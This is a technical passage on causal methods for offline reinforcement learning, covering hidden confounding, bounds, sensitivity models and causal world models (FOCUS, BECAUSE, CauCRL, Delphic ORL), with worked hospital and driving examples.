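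$$\begin{aligned}\text{treated:}\quad & 0.9\times 0.60+0.1\times 0.95=0.635\\ \text{untreated:}\quad & 0.1\times 0.40+0.9\times 0.85=0.805\end{aligned}$$

A learner that relies on these rates will withhold the treatment from everyone and predict that 80.5% will survive, but only 62.5% would. If everyone were treated, 77.5% would survive. The doctors treat mainly the severe cases, and 72% of all patients survive under their policy. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that conditioning on the logged action also changes the distribution of the hidden variable.

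More data makes the learner's estimates more precise but doesn't correct them. The 17-point gap between the recorded rates is about six standard errors with 1,000 patients and about 61 with 100,000. Pessimism about rare actions doesn't help either. The doctors chose each option half the time, so CQL's penalty is $\alpha$ for both always treating and never treating, and the ranking stays the same.

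Imitation does less harm here. A policy that imitates the doctors would treat half of the patients, as they do, and would save 70% of all patients. It would save fewer than the doctors do because it would choose whom to treat at random.

The error can grow over a sequence of decisions. *Why is Causal Inference Important for Reinforcement Learning?* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit) gives an example with two states, healthy and sick, in which the learner sees a noisy version of the state that the logging policy saw. The standard estimate of a new policy's value is then biased even with infinite data, and the bias grows with the number of steps.

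### When recorded and causal probabilities agree

Write $Y_a$ for the outcome a patient would have under action $a$. The survival rate if everyone gets $a$ is an average over two groups:

$$p(y\mid do(a))=p(a)\,p(y\mid a)+p(\text{not }a)\,p(Y_a=y\mid\text{not }a)$$

We can estimate every factor from the data except the last, which describes how the patients who did not get $a$ would have fared with it. In the example, 0.915 of the untreated patients would have survived with treatment, because most of them were mild cases. Averaging this with the treated patients' rate of 0.635 gives the correct value, 0.775. The recorded and causal probabilities are equal if and only if the two groups would have fared equally well under $a$. If the data include a state, this condition must hold among patients in the same state.

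Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, give a condition that guarantees this. Let $X$ be a set of recorded variables that includes every direct cause of the action $A$. Then

$$p(y\mid x,do(a))=p(y\mid x,a)$$

The proof takes one line of algebra. The joint probability is again a product of one factor per variable, and the factor for the action is $p(a\mid pa_A)$, where $pa_A$ are the values of its direct causes. With $u$ for everything outside $X$, $A$ and $Y$,

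$$p(y\mid x,a)=\frac{p(a\mid pa_A)\sum_{u}\prod_{i\neq A}p(v_i\mid pa_i)}{p(a\mid pa_A)\sum_{y',u}\prod_{i\neq A}p(v_i\mid pa_i)}$$

Because $x$ fixes the direct causes of the action, the action's factor is the same in every term and cancels. An intervention deletes this factor, so it gives the same fraction. If a direct cause is missing from $X$, the factor varies between terms and does not cancel.

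Schulte and Poupart then argue that a learner can count on having all the direct causes when the logging policy and the learned policy use the same observations, because the learner can then see whatever influenced the logger's actions. This holds in online learning, including off-policy learning from the agent's own past, because the agent has access to the inputs of its decisions. It also holds offline if everyone sees everything, as in the records of master games of Go from which AlphaGo first learned. The equality carries over to Q-functions because they are built from the same reward and transition probabilities.

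The condition fails when a learner studies someone who acted on information the learner can't see. In Schulte and Poupart's sports example, a player near the goal shoots only when healthy, and scores only if healthy and facing an unhealthy goalkeeper. The player and the goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. A coach who can't see the player's health finds that half the shots from close range go in. If the coach orders the player to shoot regardless of health, the chance of scoring is a quarter. The goalkeeper's health is also hidden, but it doesn't cause this discrepancy because it never influenced the decision to shoot.

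They conclude that causal modelling has the most potential in offline learning from others under partial observation. For correcting confounding, this follows from the lemma, since the other settings have no confounding to correct. The lemma does not show that causal structure is useless for other purposes, such as filling gaps in coverage. Online data can also break the condition in a small way. If a policy with a memory chose the actions but the replay buffer stores only the latest observation, the missing history may act as a hidden confounder.

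### Why no test on the record can rule it out

The hospital's record also fits a world in which all patients are alike, doctors treat half of them at random, and the treatment lowers survival from 0.805 to 0.635. This world yields the same proportions of treated and untreated survivors as the one with mild and severe cases, so no statistic computed from the record can distinguish the two. The best policy is to treat no one in this world, but everyone in the other.

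For any such record, the same construction gives a world without hidden confounding that fits the data perfectly. In that world, outcomes follow the recorded frequencies, given everything recorded before them. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) likewise notes that observational data alone cannot identify a hidden variable's effect on transitions.

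Some checks can still suggest a hidden cause. If earlier events help to predict the next state even when the present state and action are known, the recorded state is missing a variable that persists over time. But that variable may never have influenced the doctors, and this check would not detect a confounder that takes a new, independent value at every step. Every remedy therefore adds an assumption. The remedies below are ordered roughly from those that give an exact answer under strong assumptions to those that give a range under weak ones.

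### Adjusting for recorded causes

If the hospital did record severity, *back-door adjustment* can correct for it. This formula, which gave the right answer in the first vasopressin example, weights each severity by its share of all patients. It gives $0.5\times 0.60+0.5\times 0.95=0.775$ for treating everyone and $0.5\times 0.40+0.5\times 0.85=0.625$ for treating no one.

Any set $Z$ of recorded variables can replace severity if it contains no effects of $A$ and blocks every path in the causal graph from $A$ to $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $A$. Blood pressure an hour after the injection, for instance, cannot be in $Z$, because it carries part of the drug's effect. The record must also contain every action at every value of $Z$. The estimate for untreated severe patients comes from the 10% of them whom doctors left untreated.

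A Q-function that takes the full state as input makes this adjustment at every step, because it compares actions within the same state. The deployed policy does not need all of $Z$ as input. If severity won't be available at deployment, one can still use the recorded severity in training and then average over it.

### Intermediate variables, instruments and proxies

When the confounder is missing, other recorded variables can sometimes stand in for it. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) uses a variable that lies between the action and the outcome, such as the dose a patient actually takes rather than the dose prescribed. Suppose that prescriptions affect survival only through the drug, and that whether patients follow them does not depend on severity. Some patients skip a prescribed drug, and others take it without a prescription. In the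 example, with "treated" now meaning "prescribed", patients who take the drug without a prescription survive at a rate of 0.915, the number that was missing before.

Zhu and colleagues use such cases to reweight the data. A patient who took the drug on prescription and survived gets a weight of $0.775/0.635\approx 1.22$, and one who took it and died gets $0.225/0.365\approx 0.62$. Algorithms such as CQL can then train on the weighted data. The weakest assumption is the one about severity, because very ill patients may be less able to take what the doctor prescribes.

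An *instrument* is a recorded variable that affects the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of air tickets. Both prices and sales rise in the holiday season, so a learner may conclude that high prices increase sales. Fuel costs affect the price but are assumed not to affect demand, so the changes in sales that follow changes in fuel costs show the effect of price.

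In the hospital, the instrument could be the team on duty. Suppose one team treats patients as in the table, and another differs only in treating half of the mild cases instead of a tenth. The second team treats 70% of its patients, compared with 50%, and 74% survive, compared with 72%. Dividing the 2 extra survivors per hundred patients by the 20 extra treatments gives an effect of 10 percentage points. This estimate has the right sign, but it is the effect in mild cases, the only patients the teams treat differently. The average effect across all patients is 15 points. Estimating that average from this instrument requires a further assumption, such as that the treatment helps everyone equally.

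A *proxy* is a recorded variable that is affected by the hidden one. Adjusting for it is often not enough. Suppose nurses flag patients as severe, and are right 80% of the time in both groups. Back-door adjustment for the flag gives a survival rate of 0.659 with treatment and 0.775 without, so the estimated effect still has the wrong sign. But if we know how often the flag is wrong, we can calculate the true share of severe cases. The nurses flagged 74% of the treated patients, so the true share among them, $q$, satisfies $0.8q+0.2(1-q)=0.74$, which gives $q=0.9$.

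In practice, nobody knows the error rates, so *proximal causal learning* uses a second proxy instead. One proxy may be related to the action but must not affect the outcome, and the other may be related to the outcome but must not be affected by the action. Together, they must reflect all the relevant variation in the hidden variable. The thesis develops estimators with guarantees for both instruments and proxies, but notes that real datasets may not satisfy the assumptions.

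### Sensitivity models

If no such variable exists, one can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the treatment in the example did nothing. The death rate is 36.5% among treated patients and 19.5% among untreated ones, so patients who would die either way would have had odds of treatment of $0.365/0.195\approx 1.87$, compared with odds of 1 overall. A hidden variable that can raise or lower the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.87 is therefore enough to account for the apparent harm, and severity in the example changes them by a factor of 9.

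A *sensitivity model* generalizes this. The user chooses a limit $\Gamma$ on how much the hidden variable can affect the choice of action, and the method computes the range of policy values that fit both the data and the limit. Setting $\Gamma=1$ assumes no hidden confounding, and a larger $\Gamma$ gives a wider range.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2020 work by Namkoong and colleagues that limits the odds ratio at each decision. If confounding can occur at every decision, the bounds grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions multiplies to about 58. In demonstrations on sepsis care and on a trial with autistic children, the conclusions held at a $\Gamma$ above 5 when only one decision was confounded, but the bounds became uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of around 1.5 when every decision could be confounded.

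*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate if its range is narrow and collecting more data if the range is wide. This is good advice only if $\Gamma$, the assumed limit on the strength of confounding, is large enough. The user has to choose $\Gamma$ because it can't be determined from the data, so a range can be narrow simply because the user assumed weak confounding.

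### Bounds on a policy's value

We can also bound survival without assuming anything about the strength of the confounder. The unknown survival rate in the earlier average must lie between 0 and 1, so treating everyone saves between $0.5\times 0.635\approx 0.32$ and 0.82 of patients, and treating no one saves between 0.40 and 0.90. Each range contains the true survival rate, but the two overlap. Ranges computed this way always overlap for a single choice between two options, because the lowest possible survival with treatment is at most the share of patients treated, and the highest possible survival without it is at least that share.

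Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend such bounds to long sequences of decisions. Let $\tilde R$ and $\tilde T$ be the average reward and transition frequencies in the record, $\beta(a\mid s)$ the recorded frequency of each action, and $r_{\min}$ the lowest possible reward. Their *causal Bellman equation* for the lower bound is

$$\underline V(s)=\sum_a\beta(a\mid s)\Big[\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\tilde R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\underline V(s')\Big)+\big(1-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\underline V(s')\Big)\Big]$$

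The equation for the lower bound uses the logged reward and next state when the new policy agrees with the logged action. Otherwise, it uses the lowest reward and a move to the worst state. The equation for the upper bound uses the highest reward and the best state instead.

The causal temporal-difference algorithm estimates the lower bound directly from the recorded steps, without a model of the environment or the logging policy. For each step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with action $a_t$ and reward $r_t$, it does the following:

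1. It finds the state $s^*$ with the lowest current estimate.
2. It updates a "trace" for every state, which measures how much the state should share in the coming correction. All traces shrink by the factor $\gamma\lambda\,\pi(a_{t-1}\mid s_{t-1})$, where $\lambda$ is a decay rate between 0 and 1, and the trace of $s_t$ then goes up by 1.
3. It computes the error
$$\delta_t=\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big(r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)+\big(1-\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\big(r_{\min}+\gamma V(s^*)\big)-V(s_t)$$
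4. It changes the estimate of every state by a small multiple of $\delta_t$ times that state's trace.

Unlike ordinary off-policy methods, this algorithm doesn't divide by the probability of the logged action, because that probability depends on the hidden variable and the learner cannot recover it. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the estimates converge to the bounds if the updates take effect at the end of each episode, and that the bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions.

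The first test of the algorithm used a grid where a hidden wind pushes the agent and confounds the data, because the logging policy can observe the wind. With 50,000 recorded samples, three standard methods gave estimates far from the true value, while the new bounds contained it. The method also covers missing actions, since the bounds held in a second test where the logging policy never took some of the actions that the new policy needed.

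Bounds that contain the true value can still be too wide to be useful. Suppose a policy agrees with 90% of the logged actions, every logged step gives a reward of 1 and stays in a good state, and there is a bad state with value 0 that the system can never leave. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value estimated from the log is 100, but the lower bound is $0.9/(1-0.99\times 0.9)\approx 8.3$. The method also assumes that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step. This may hold for gusts of wind, but not for the severity of an illness, which can last for days.

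Bounds may be more useful as a starting point for further learning. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses the causal Bellman equation to turn confounded records into extra reward signals for an agent. The agent then trains online, where it can correct errors carried over from the records.

### Counterfactual rollouts

With continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the bounds become useless, because the logger takes any exact action with probability zero. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by assuming smoothness. They ask what the next state would have been under action $a$, given that the demonstrator in fact chose $a'$:

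$$\mathcal T(s,a,a',s')=P\big(S'_a=s'\mid S=s,\,A=a'\big)$$

This is the recorded transition probability when $a=a'$, but the record does not determine it when $a \neq a'$. Averaging over the demonstrator's choices $a'$ gives the true effect of $a$, as averaging 0.635 and 0.915 did in the hospital example. The smoothness assumption is that $\mathcal T$ changes only gradually as $s$, $a$ or $a'$ changes, so outcomes of actions close to the demonstrator's must resemble recorded ones.

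Their method, CauCRL, learns to reach goals, and trains on successful demonstrations plus a set of states that less skilled behaviour led to, such as falling into lava. It works as follows:

1. It fits a model of which action the demonstrator takes in each state.
2. It fits a neural network to $\mathcal T$. Where $a=a'$, the network learns the recorded next states. Where they differ, training pulls its predictions towards the bad states, and a limit on the network's weights keeps them from changing too abruptly.
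3. It simulates the learner's policy. At each step it draws a demonstrator's action from the first model and then a next state from the network. It does this even at the first step, because reusing the recorded action would bring the confounding back.
4. It trains a value function on the simulated futures, improves the policy and repeats from step 3.

With the true worst-case $\mathcal T$, the resulting value would be a guaranteed lower bound. The trained network only approximates it.

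Huang and colleagues tested CauCRL on three tasks, with five random seeds each. In every task, a short route is dangerous under conditions that only the demonstrator can see, and a longer route is safe.

| Task | Hidden condition | Success, CauCRL | Success, same method on recorded futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | Wind that can push the agent into lava | 0.919 | 0.513 |
| Point maze | Three swamp cells, each active 30% of the time | 1.000 | 0.347 |
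| Ant maze, with a four-legged robot | Two rockfall zones, each active in 40% of episodes | 0.815 | 0.629 |

In the point maze, the ordinary method always took the short route, and its success rate was close to $0.7^3=0.343$, the chance that all three cells are inactive. In the corridor, CauCRL always took the safe route, although that route takes about 39 steps instead of 13.

The ant maze comparison is less fair, because CauCRL also trained on forced crossings, in which the researchers overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and recorded the collisions. Few hospitals could collect experimental data like these. All three tasks also favor a pessimistic method, because the hidden danger is real and some demonstrations show a safe way around it. If the hidden condition were harmless, the same caution would only make the route longer.

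### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) splits the variance of a value estimate into three parts, which come from randomness in the environment, limited data, and differences between worlds that fit the data equally well. The third part, called *delphic uncertainty*, remains even with infinite data. In the hospital example, treating everyone has a value of 0.775 in one world and 0.635 in the other, and both worlds fit the record equally well.

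Their algorithm trains several models, each with its own invented hidden variable $z$, to reproduce both the logged actions and the recorded returns. It then computes the new policy's Q-value in each model and subtracts a multiple of the variance between models from the training targets of CQL:

$$y'(s,a)=y(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w^\pi(s,a)\big)$$

The method keeps CQL's penalty, so it guards against both rare actions and confounded ones. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this kind of combination.

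In a simulation of intensive care where diabetes status was hidden, the measured delphic uncertainty rose as the confounding grew stronger and did not shrink with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, the only simulated treatment whose effect depended on diabetes.

Pace and colleagues then used records of over 33,000 real stays in intensive care. They hid up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnoses, from the learner, but used them to estimate how good the learned policies were. Here $\Gamma$ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of an action under two values of the hidden variable.

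| Hidden from the learner | $\Gamma$ | Imitation | CQL | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

The margins of error were roughly 1 point. The penalty made little difference when confounding was weak, but improved on CQL by 2 to 6 points when it was strong. With all 14 variables hidden, CQL did no better than imitation. Six clinicians, who compared the policies' actions without knowing which policy had chosen them, also gave the method some support.

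These scores are estimates from the same records, and they are free of confounding only if nothing else is missing. Pace and colleagues note that the data lack some of what guides doctors, such as medical history. Disagreement between models is also not a bound, because the models cover only the possibilities that their designs and starting assumptions allow, and they may all agree on a wrong answer. Pace and colleagues say that their method needs less expert knowledge than choosing a $\Gamma$, but the choice of models is also an assumption about the hidden variable, and a doctor would find it harder to inspect than a $\Gamma$.

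The $\Gamma$ column shows how strongly recorded variables influenced treatment. Hiding a single one often gave a ratio above 10. In long sequences, sensitivity bounds stop being informative at around 1.5, and that limit is on the odds ratio, which is even larger than the ratio in the column. The largest ratio may come from a few unusual states, but anyone who assumes a $\Gamma$ of 1.5 for a hospital record should explain why the missing variables matter so much less than the recorded ones.

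### What to find out about how decisions were made

The logged data alone cannot settle whether hidden causes influenced the actions, so the most useful evidence often comes from the people or systems that made the decisions. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between what a driver sees, what the car's sensors record and what the trained agent will see in use. Most offline methods assume that all three are the same. For confounding, the difference between the first two matters. If the sensors recorded everything the driver used, adjustment can work even if the agent later sees less.

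If software chose the actions, its inputs are known, and storing them with each decision satisfies the condition in Schulte and Poupart's lemma. If people chose the actions, analysts can ask them what they looked at and add it to the record, or at least find a proxy for it. Staff rotas, shortages and protocol changes may serve as instrumental variables if they affected patients only through treatment.

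Even a rough answer can narrow the bounds on the treatment's effect. Suppose the doctors in the example say only that they tended to treat the sicker patients. If so, the untreated patients would have done at least as well with treatment as the treated ones did, so treating everyone would save at least 63.5% of patients. By the same reasoning, treating no one would save at most 80.5%. The effect of the treatment then lies between −17 and +41.5 percentage points, which makes the recorded difference of −17 the worst case. Without the doctors' answer, the bounds are −58.5 and +41.5.

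That range still includes both harm and benefit, so the doctors' statement is not enough to identify the best policy. A randomised trial would identify it, at least for patients like those in the trial. If a full trial is impossible, randomising treatment only when doctors are undecided would identify the effect for those patients, but not for patients whom doctors always or never treat.

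## Training on causes and dropping inputs that merely correlate

Even when a record contains every cause of an outcome, a model can make wrong predictions by relying on other variables that merely correlate with those causes. The logging policy often created these correlations, and a new policy can break them. One remedy is to identify which inputs are causes and train only on those.

### How a logging policy creates spurious variables

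*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car whose speed depends on the accelerator and the brake but not on the windscreen wipers. In the rain, drivers turn on the wipers and also brake more. A model trained only on rainy days may predict that the car slows down whenever the wipers are on, and a planner using it might turn on the wipers to stop the car. This correlation comes from the drivers' habits. The later journal version, *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models*, likewise attributes such relations to the preferences of the policy that collected the data.

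The same thing could happen in a hospital. Suppose doctors who start vasopressin usually insert an arterial line, a catheter that measures blood pressure continuously, in the same hour. The line then predicts the rise in blood pressure almost as well as the drug does. If a new policy gives the drug to patients without a line, a model that attributes part of the rise to the line will underestimate the drug's effect. Unlike in hidden confounding, the record contains the true cause, which is the drug.

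An input that doesn't cause an outcome can still help predict it. For example, wipers that are on indicate a wet road, so if the record omits the state of the road, the wiper setting improves predictions of braking distance. This remains true as long as the driver still turns the wipers on in the rain, but the setting becomes misleading once the new policy controls the wipers. The decision to drop an input should therefore consider whether the process behind the correlation will change.

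### A regression with a cause and a near copy of it

Let the outcome $Y$ equal a cause $C$, which has variance 1. The record also contains $S$, which equals $C$ plus independent noise of variance 0.01. We fit $Y$ by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, here 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited data, the weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.11\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_C\\ w_S\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

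Now suppose a new policy makes $S$ independent of $C$, with variance 1.

| Inputs | Weights | Squared error in the record | Squared error under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $S$ | 0.498 and 0.452 | 0.0045 | 0.457 |
| $C$ only | 0.909 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| $S$ only | 0.901 | 0.018 | 1.81 |

The fit spreads the weight over both inputs because the penalty squares the weights, so two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1. Under the new policy, this model's error grows a hundredfold. Testing on held-out data from the old policy would not reveal the problem, and the model with both inputs would even score better there.

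### The argument for a causal model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues use a linear model of this kind to argue for FOCUS, their method for learning a causal model of the environment from a fixed record. Let $S$ equal $g$ times $C$ plus noise, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on $S$. In the example, $g=1$ and $\lambda=0.452$. They claim that without a penalty, every $\lambda$ fits the record equally well as long as the weight on $C$ falls by $\lambda g$. The penalty selects a solution with some weight on $S$.

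The claim is true only if $S$ is an exact multiple of $C$. The proof drops the noise in $S$ because it averages to zero, but squared error also depends on the variance of the noise. In the example, a weight of $\lambda$ on $S$ adds $0.01\lambda^2$ to the error, so the error is smallest only at $\lambda=0$. If the record includes all the causes and $S$ contains any noise of its own, an unpenalised linear fit to unlimited data gives the causal answer without a causal graph.

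The harm must therefore have another cause, and one is the penalty. Reducing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the weight on $S$ to 0.083 and the error under the new policy to 0.014.

Finite data can cause the same problem even when the model is fitted without a penalty. Suppose $Y$ also contains noise of variance 1, and we have 100 records. Estimation then adds about 0.02 to the error under the old policy but about 2 under the new one, because $C$ and $S$ are hard to tell apart in the data. With 10,000 records, the error added under the new policy falls to 0.02. A model that uses only $C$ adds about 0.01 under either policy with 100 records.

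If $S$ is an exact copy of $C$, every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly, and more data of the same kind will not help choose among them. Data from places with different habits might help, because $S$ could vary separately from $C$ there.

To extend the argument to reinforcement learning, Zhu, Chen and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's real return $J(\pi)$ and the return $J_\psi(\pi)$ in the learned model:

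$$|J_\psi(\pi)-J(\pi)|\le\frac{2\sqrt2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}+\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}\,s_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[n_s\epsilon_c+(1+g_{\max})\,\lambda_{\max}N\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ limits how far the policy departs from the logging policy, $s_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a state variable, $n_s$ is the number of state variables, and $\epsilon_c$ is the error that remains when the model's only inputs are the true causes. $N$ is the number of spurious inputs, summed over all the variables that the model predicts. With a correct causal graph, $N=0$ and the last term is zero.

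The bound is too loose to show how much dropping spurious inputs helps. With $\gamma=0.99$, and rewards and state variables no larger than 1, a single spurious input with $\lambda=0.452$ and $g=1$ adds about 4,500 to the bound, although no policy can have a discounted return above 100. A smaller upper bound also does not prove a smaller error. The theory covers only linear models and assumes the true causal graph is known, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one has to learn the graph from data.

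### Learning the graph from the record

FOCUS learns the graph with tests of *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given some others if, once we know those others, neither variable tells us anything more about the other one. The method works as follows:

1. For every input at step $t$ (a state variable or the action) and every state variable at step $t+1$, it tests whether the two are independent, given the other variables at step $t$. The test can detect nonlinear relations and returns a p-value.
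2. It sorts the p-values and looks for a gap between the small and the large ones. Pairs below the gap get an arrow.
3. It gives each next-state variable its own copy of a neural network and sets every input without an arrow to zero.
4. It trains a policy inside this masked model with MOPO, which lowers the reward where the model is uncertain.

The future cannot cause the past, so every arrow between steps must run from $t$ to $t+1$, which greatly reduces the number of tests. Each test has to condition on variables at step $t$, because they may be common causes, as rain is for wipers and braking. Conditioning on variables at $t+1$ can create a false link, because they may be common effects. Suppose an alarm sounds if either the wipers were on or the car is now slow. If the alarm sounds and the wipers were off, the car must be slow, even if the wipers and the car's speed don't affect each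 other.

The tests are least reliable in the same cases as the regression, which are also the cases where knowing the graph would help most. With outcome noise of variance 1, a linear test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the contribution of $C$, given $S$, in only about one in six samples of 100 records. Detecting it in four out of five samples takes about 800 records per sample. If $S$ is an exact copy of $C$, neither adds anything once the other is known, so the test drops both.

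Another difficulty is that standard causal discovery methods assume i.i.d. data, while the steps of a recorded episode depend on one another. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) points this out in its work on learning a causal model of the environment from biased offline data. A test that treats each step as an independent draw can overstate the certainty of a causal arrow.

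### What FOCUS achieved

Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested structure learning on a toy car with a known graph. The state has six variables: direction, speed, two components of velocity and two coordinates of position. The action is the steering angle. If the logging policy keeps the speed constant, the sideways velocity almost determines the forward velocity, so the sideways velocity becomes a spurious predictor of forward movement.

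Using a million samples, FOCUS classified 99.3% of the 42 possible arrows correctly, which is about one error in every three or four runs. Accuracy fell to 62% with a linear test and to 65% when the test also conditioned on variables at $t+1$. LNCM, a method designed for learners that can experiment, scored 52%, close to guessing.

The returns were less consistent:

| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM |
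|---|---|---|---|
| Car, random policy | 68.1 | −30.3 | 9.9 |
| Car, medium policy | −58.9 | −50.1 | −5.4 |
| Car, replay of training | 86.2 | 46.2 | 11.4 |
| Pendulum, random policy | 23.5 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum, medium policy | 24.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum, replay of training | 49.2 | 43.4 | 16.3 |

The margins of error were wide, at 20.9 for FOCUS and 49.9 for MOPO on the random car data. In both tasks, the advantage of FOCUS over MOPO was smaller on the replay data, which are the most varied, than on the random data. This fits the theory, since varied data weaken the correlation between causes and spurious variables.

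All three methods failed on the medium car data. A single half-trained policy produced these data, which follow one fixed route from start to destination. Masking a misleading input does not add examples of driving anywhere else.

The comparison includes only one task from the standard MuJoCo robot simulator, the pendulum, in which a pole is balanced on a cart. MuJoCo computes many small steps between recorded observations, and over these steps each variable comes to affect almost all the others. According to Zhu, Chen and colleagues, this makes the causal graph fully connected on most MuJoCo tasks, which reduces FOCUS to MOPO, but the pendulum is an exception.

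Hospital records may have the same problem. Within an hour, a drug can change blood pressure, which can change urine output and lactate. The causal graph for hourly data may therefore be dense even if each drug directly affects only one or two variables. Shorter intervals would give a sparser graph, but few hospitals record every variable that often.

### Masks on learned features

FOCUS needs state variables that mean something individually. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *BECAUSE*, apply the mask to learned features instead. Their model has the form

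$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}M\,\mu(s')$$

where $\phi$ and $\mu$ are lists of features that networks compute from the present and next step. The matrix $M$ plays the role of the causal graph, and a zero in it means that one feature does not affect another. BECAUSE works as follows:

1. It starts with every entry of $M$ equal to 1 and trains $\phi$ and $\mu$ to predict the next state.
2. At regular intervals, it runs a conditional independence test for each entry of $M$ and removes the connections that the data do not support. Training of the features then continues with the new $M$.
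3. It averages the estimates of $M$ from different batches of data, with weights meant to correct for hidden confounding.
4. It trains another network to give a high score to state-action pairs that are rare in the record.
5. When it plans, it subtracts this score from the reward.

As the paper writes them, the weights in step 3 do not achieve their stated purpose. They weight each possible value of the hidden variable by the probability that the logging policy would take the action given that value. For the severe and mild patients in the earlier example, this gives $(0.5\times0.9\times0.60+0.5\times0.1\times0.95)/0.5=0.635$, which is the recorded survival rate of treated patients, not the rate of 0.775 that would result if everyone were treated. The evidence for BECAUSE is therefore better read as support for masks and pessimism.

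Lin and colleagues assume that $M$ is the same in training and in use. The environment may contain new combinations of objects, but the same features must affect the same features. For example, if a robot is trained where keys open doors, the assumption allows more doors but not doors that open with a button. They also assume that the structure stays the same over time, which they call a limitation for long or changing tasks.

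The experiments cover 18 tasks, which combine three environments, three sources of data (a random, a medium and an expert policy) and two test conditions (unchanged and changed). In the first environment, a robot arm lifts a block, and the changed version has a different link between the block's colour and its position. In the second, an agent collects keys to open doors, and the changed version has a different number of doors. In the third, an agent stages collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians for safety testing, and the changed version has a different number of pedestrians. BECAUSE had the highest success rate in eight of the nine unchanged tasks and eight of the nine changed ones.

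Removing parts of the method had these effects on average success:

| Version | Unchanged environments | Changed environments |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| Without causal discovery (everything connected) | 57.9% | 33.2% |
| Without pessimism | 64.4% | 32.4% |
| Mask learned without repeated updates | 39.3% | 25.2% |

In the changed environments, causal discovery and pessimism each added about 10 points, so the mask did not replace pessimism. Causal discovery also helped by about the same proportion in the unchanged environments. Part of its benefit may therefore be statistical, because a model with fewer connections has less to estimate. A mask can also hurt performance, since the version that learned its mask without repeated updates (last row) did worse than the version with no mask.

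### Causal confusion in imitation

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example of a spurious input. A model learns to drive from camera images of a human's trips, and the dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the images include the dashboard, the model can predict braking from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. The same model trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

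A policy that relies on a merely correlated input can score well on held-out data and still fail when deployed. Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking once every 20 steps. A policy that repeats the previous action will match the driver's action on 95% of held-out steps, but if it starts out not braking when it drives the car itself, it will never brake.

de Haan and colleagues created this situation in five standard tasks by adding the previous action to the input, for instance as a small number in the corner of an Atari screen. Every policy had almost no error on held-out expert data. With the extra input, the policies needed many more demonstrations to act equally well, or failed altogether. In Pong, the extra input even improved the held-out error while lowering the score in the game. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. The model that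 saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better but needed more than twice as many interventions.

Tests on the demonstrations could not reveal the true causes of the expert's actions. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carried about the expert's next action, first on its own and then given the previous state and action.

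| Input | Information alone (bits) | Information given the previous step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Spurious input | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The car's next state follows exactly from its previous state and action, so once those are known, the current state adds almost no information. A standard discovery algorithm would identify none of the inputs as a cause. Such algorithms assume *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, and deterministic steps violate this assumption.

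They solve this by experiment. They train a single network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then search for the right subset in one of two ways. In the first, they run the policies for different subsets in the environment and use linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the return. In the second, an expert labels the states on which these policies disagree most. The first method found the true causes within tens of episodes on the hill-climbing and hopping tasks. The second also worked on those tasks, with far fewer labels than DAgger needs, but was ineffective on the Atari games.

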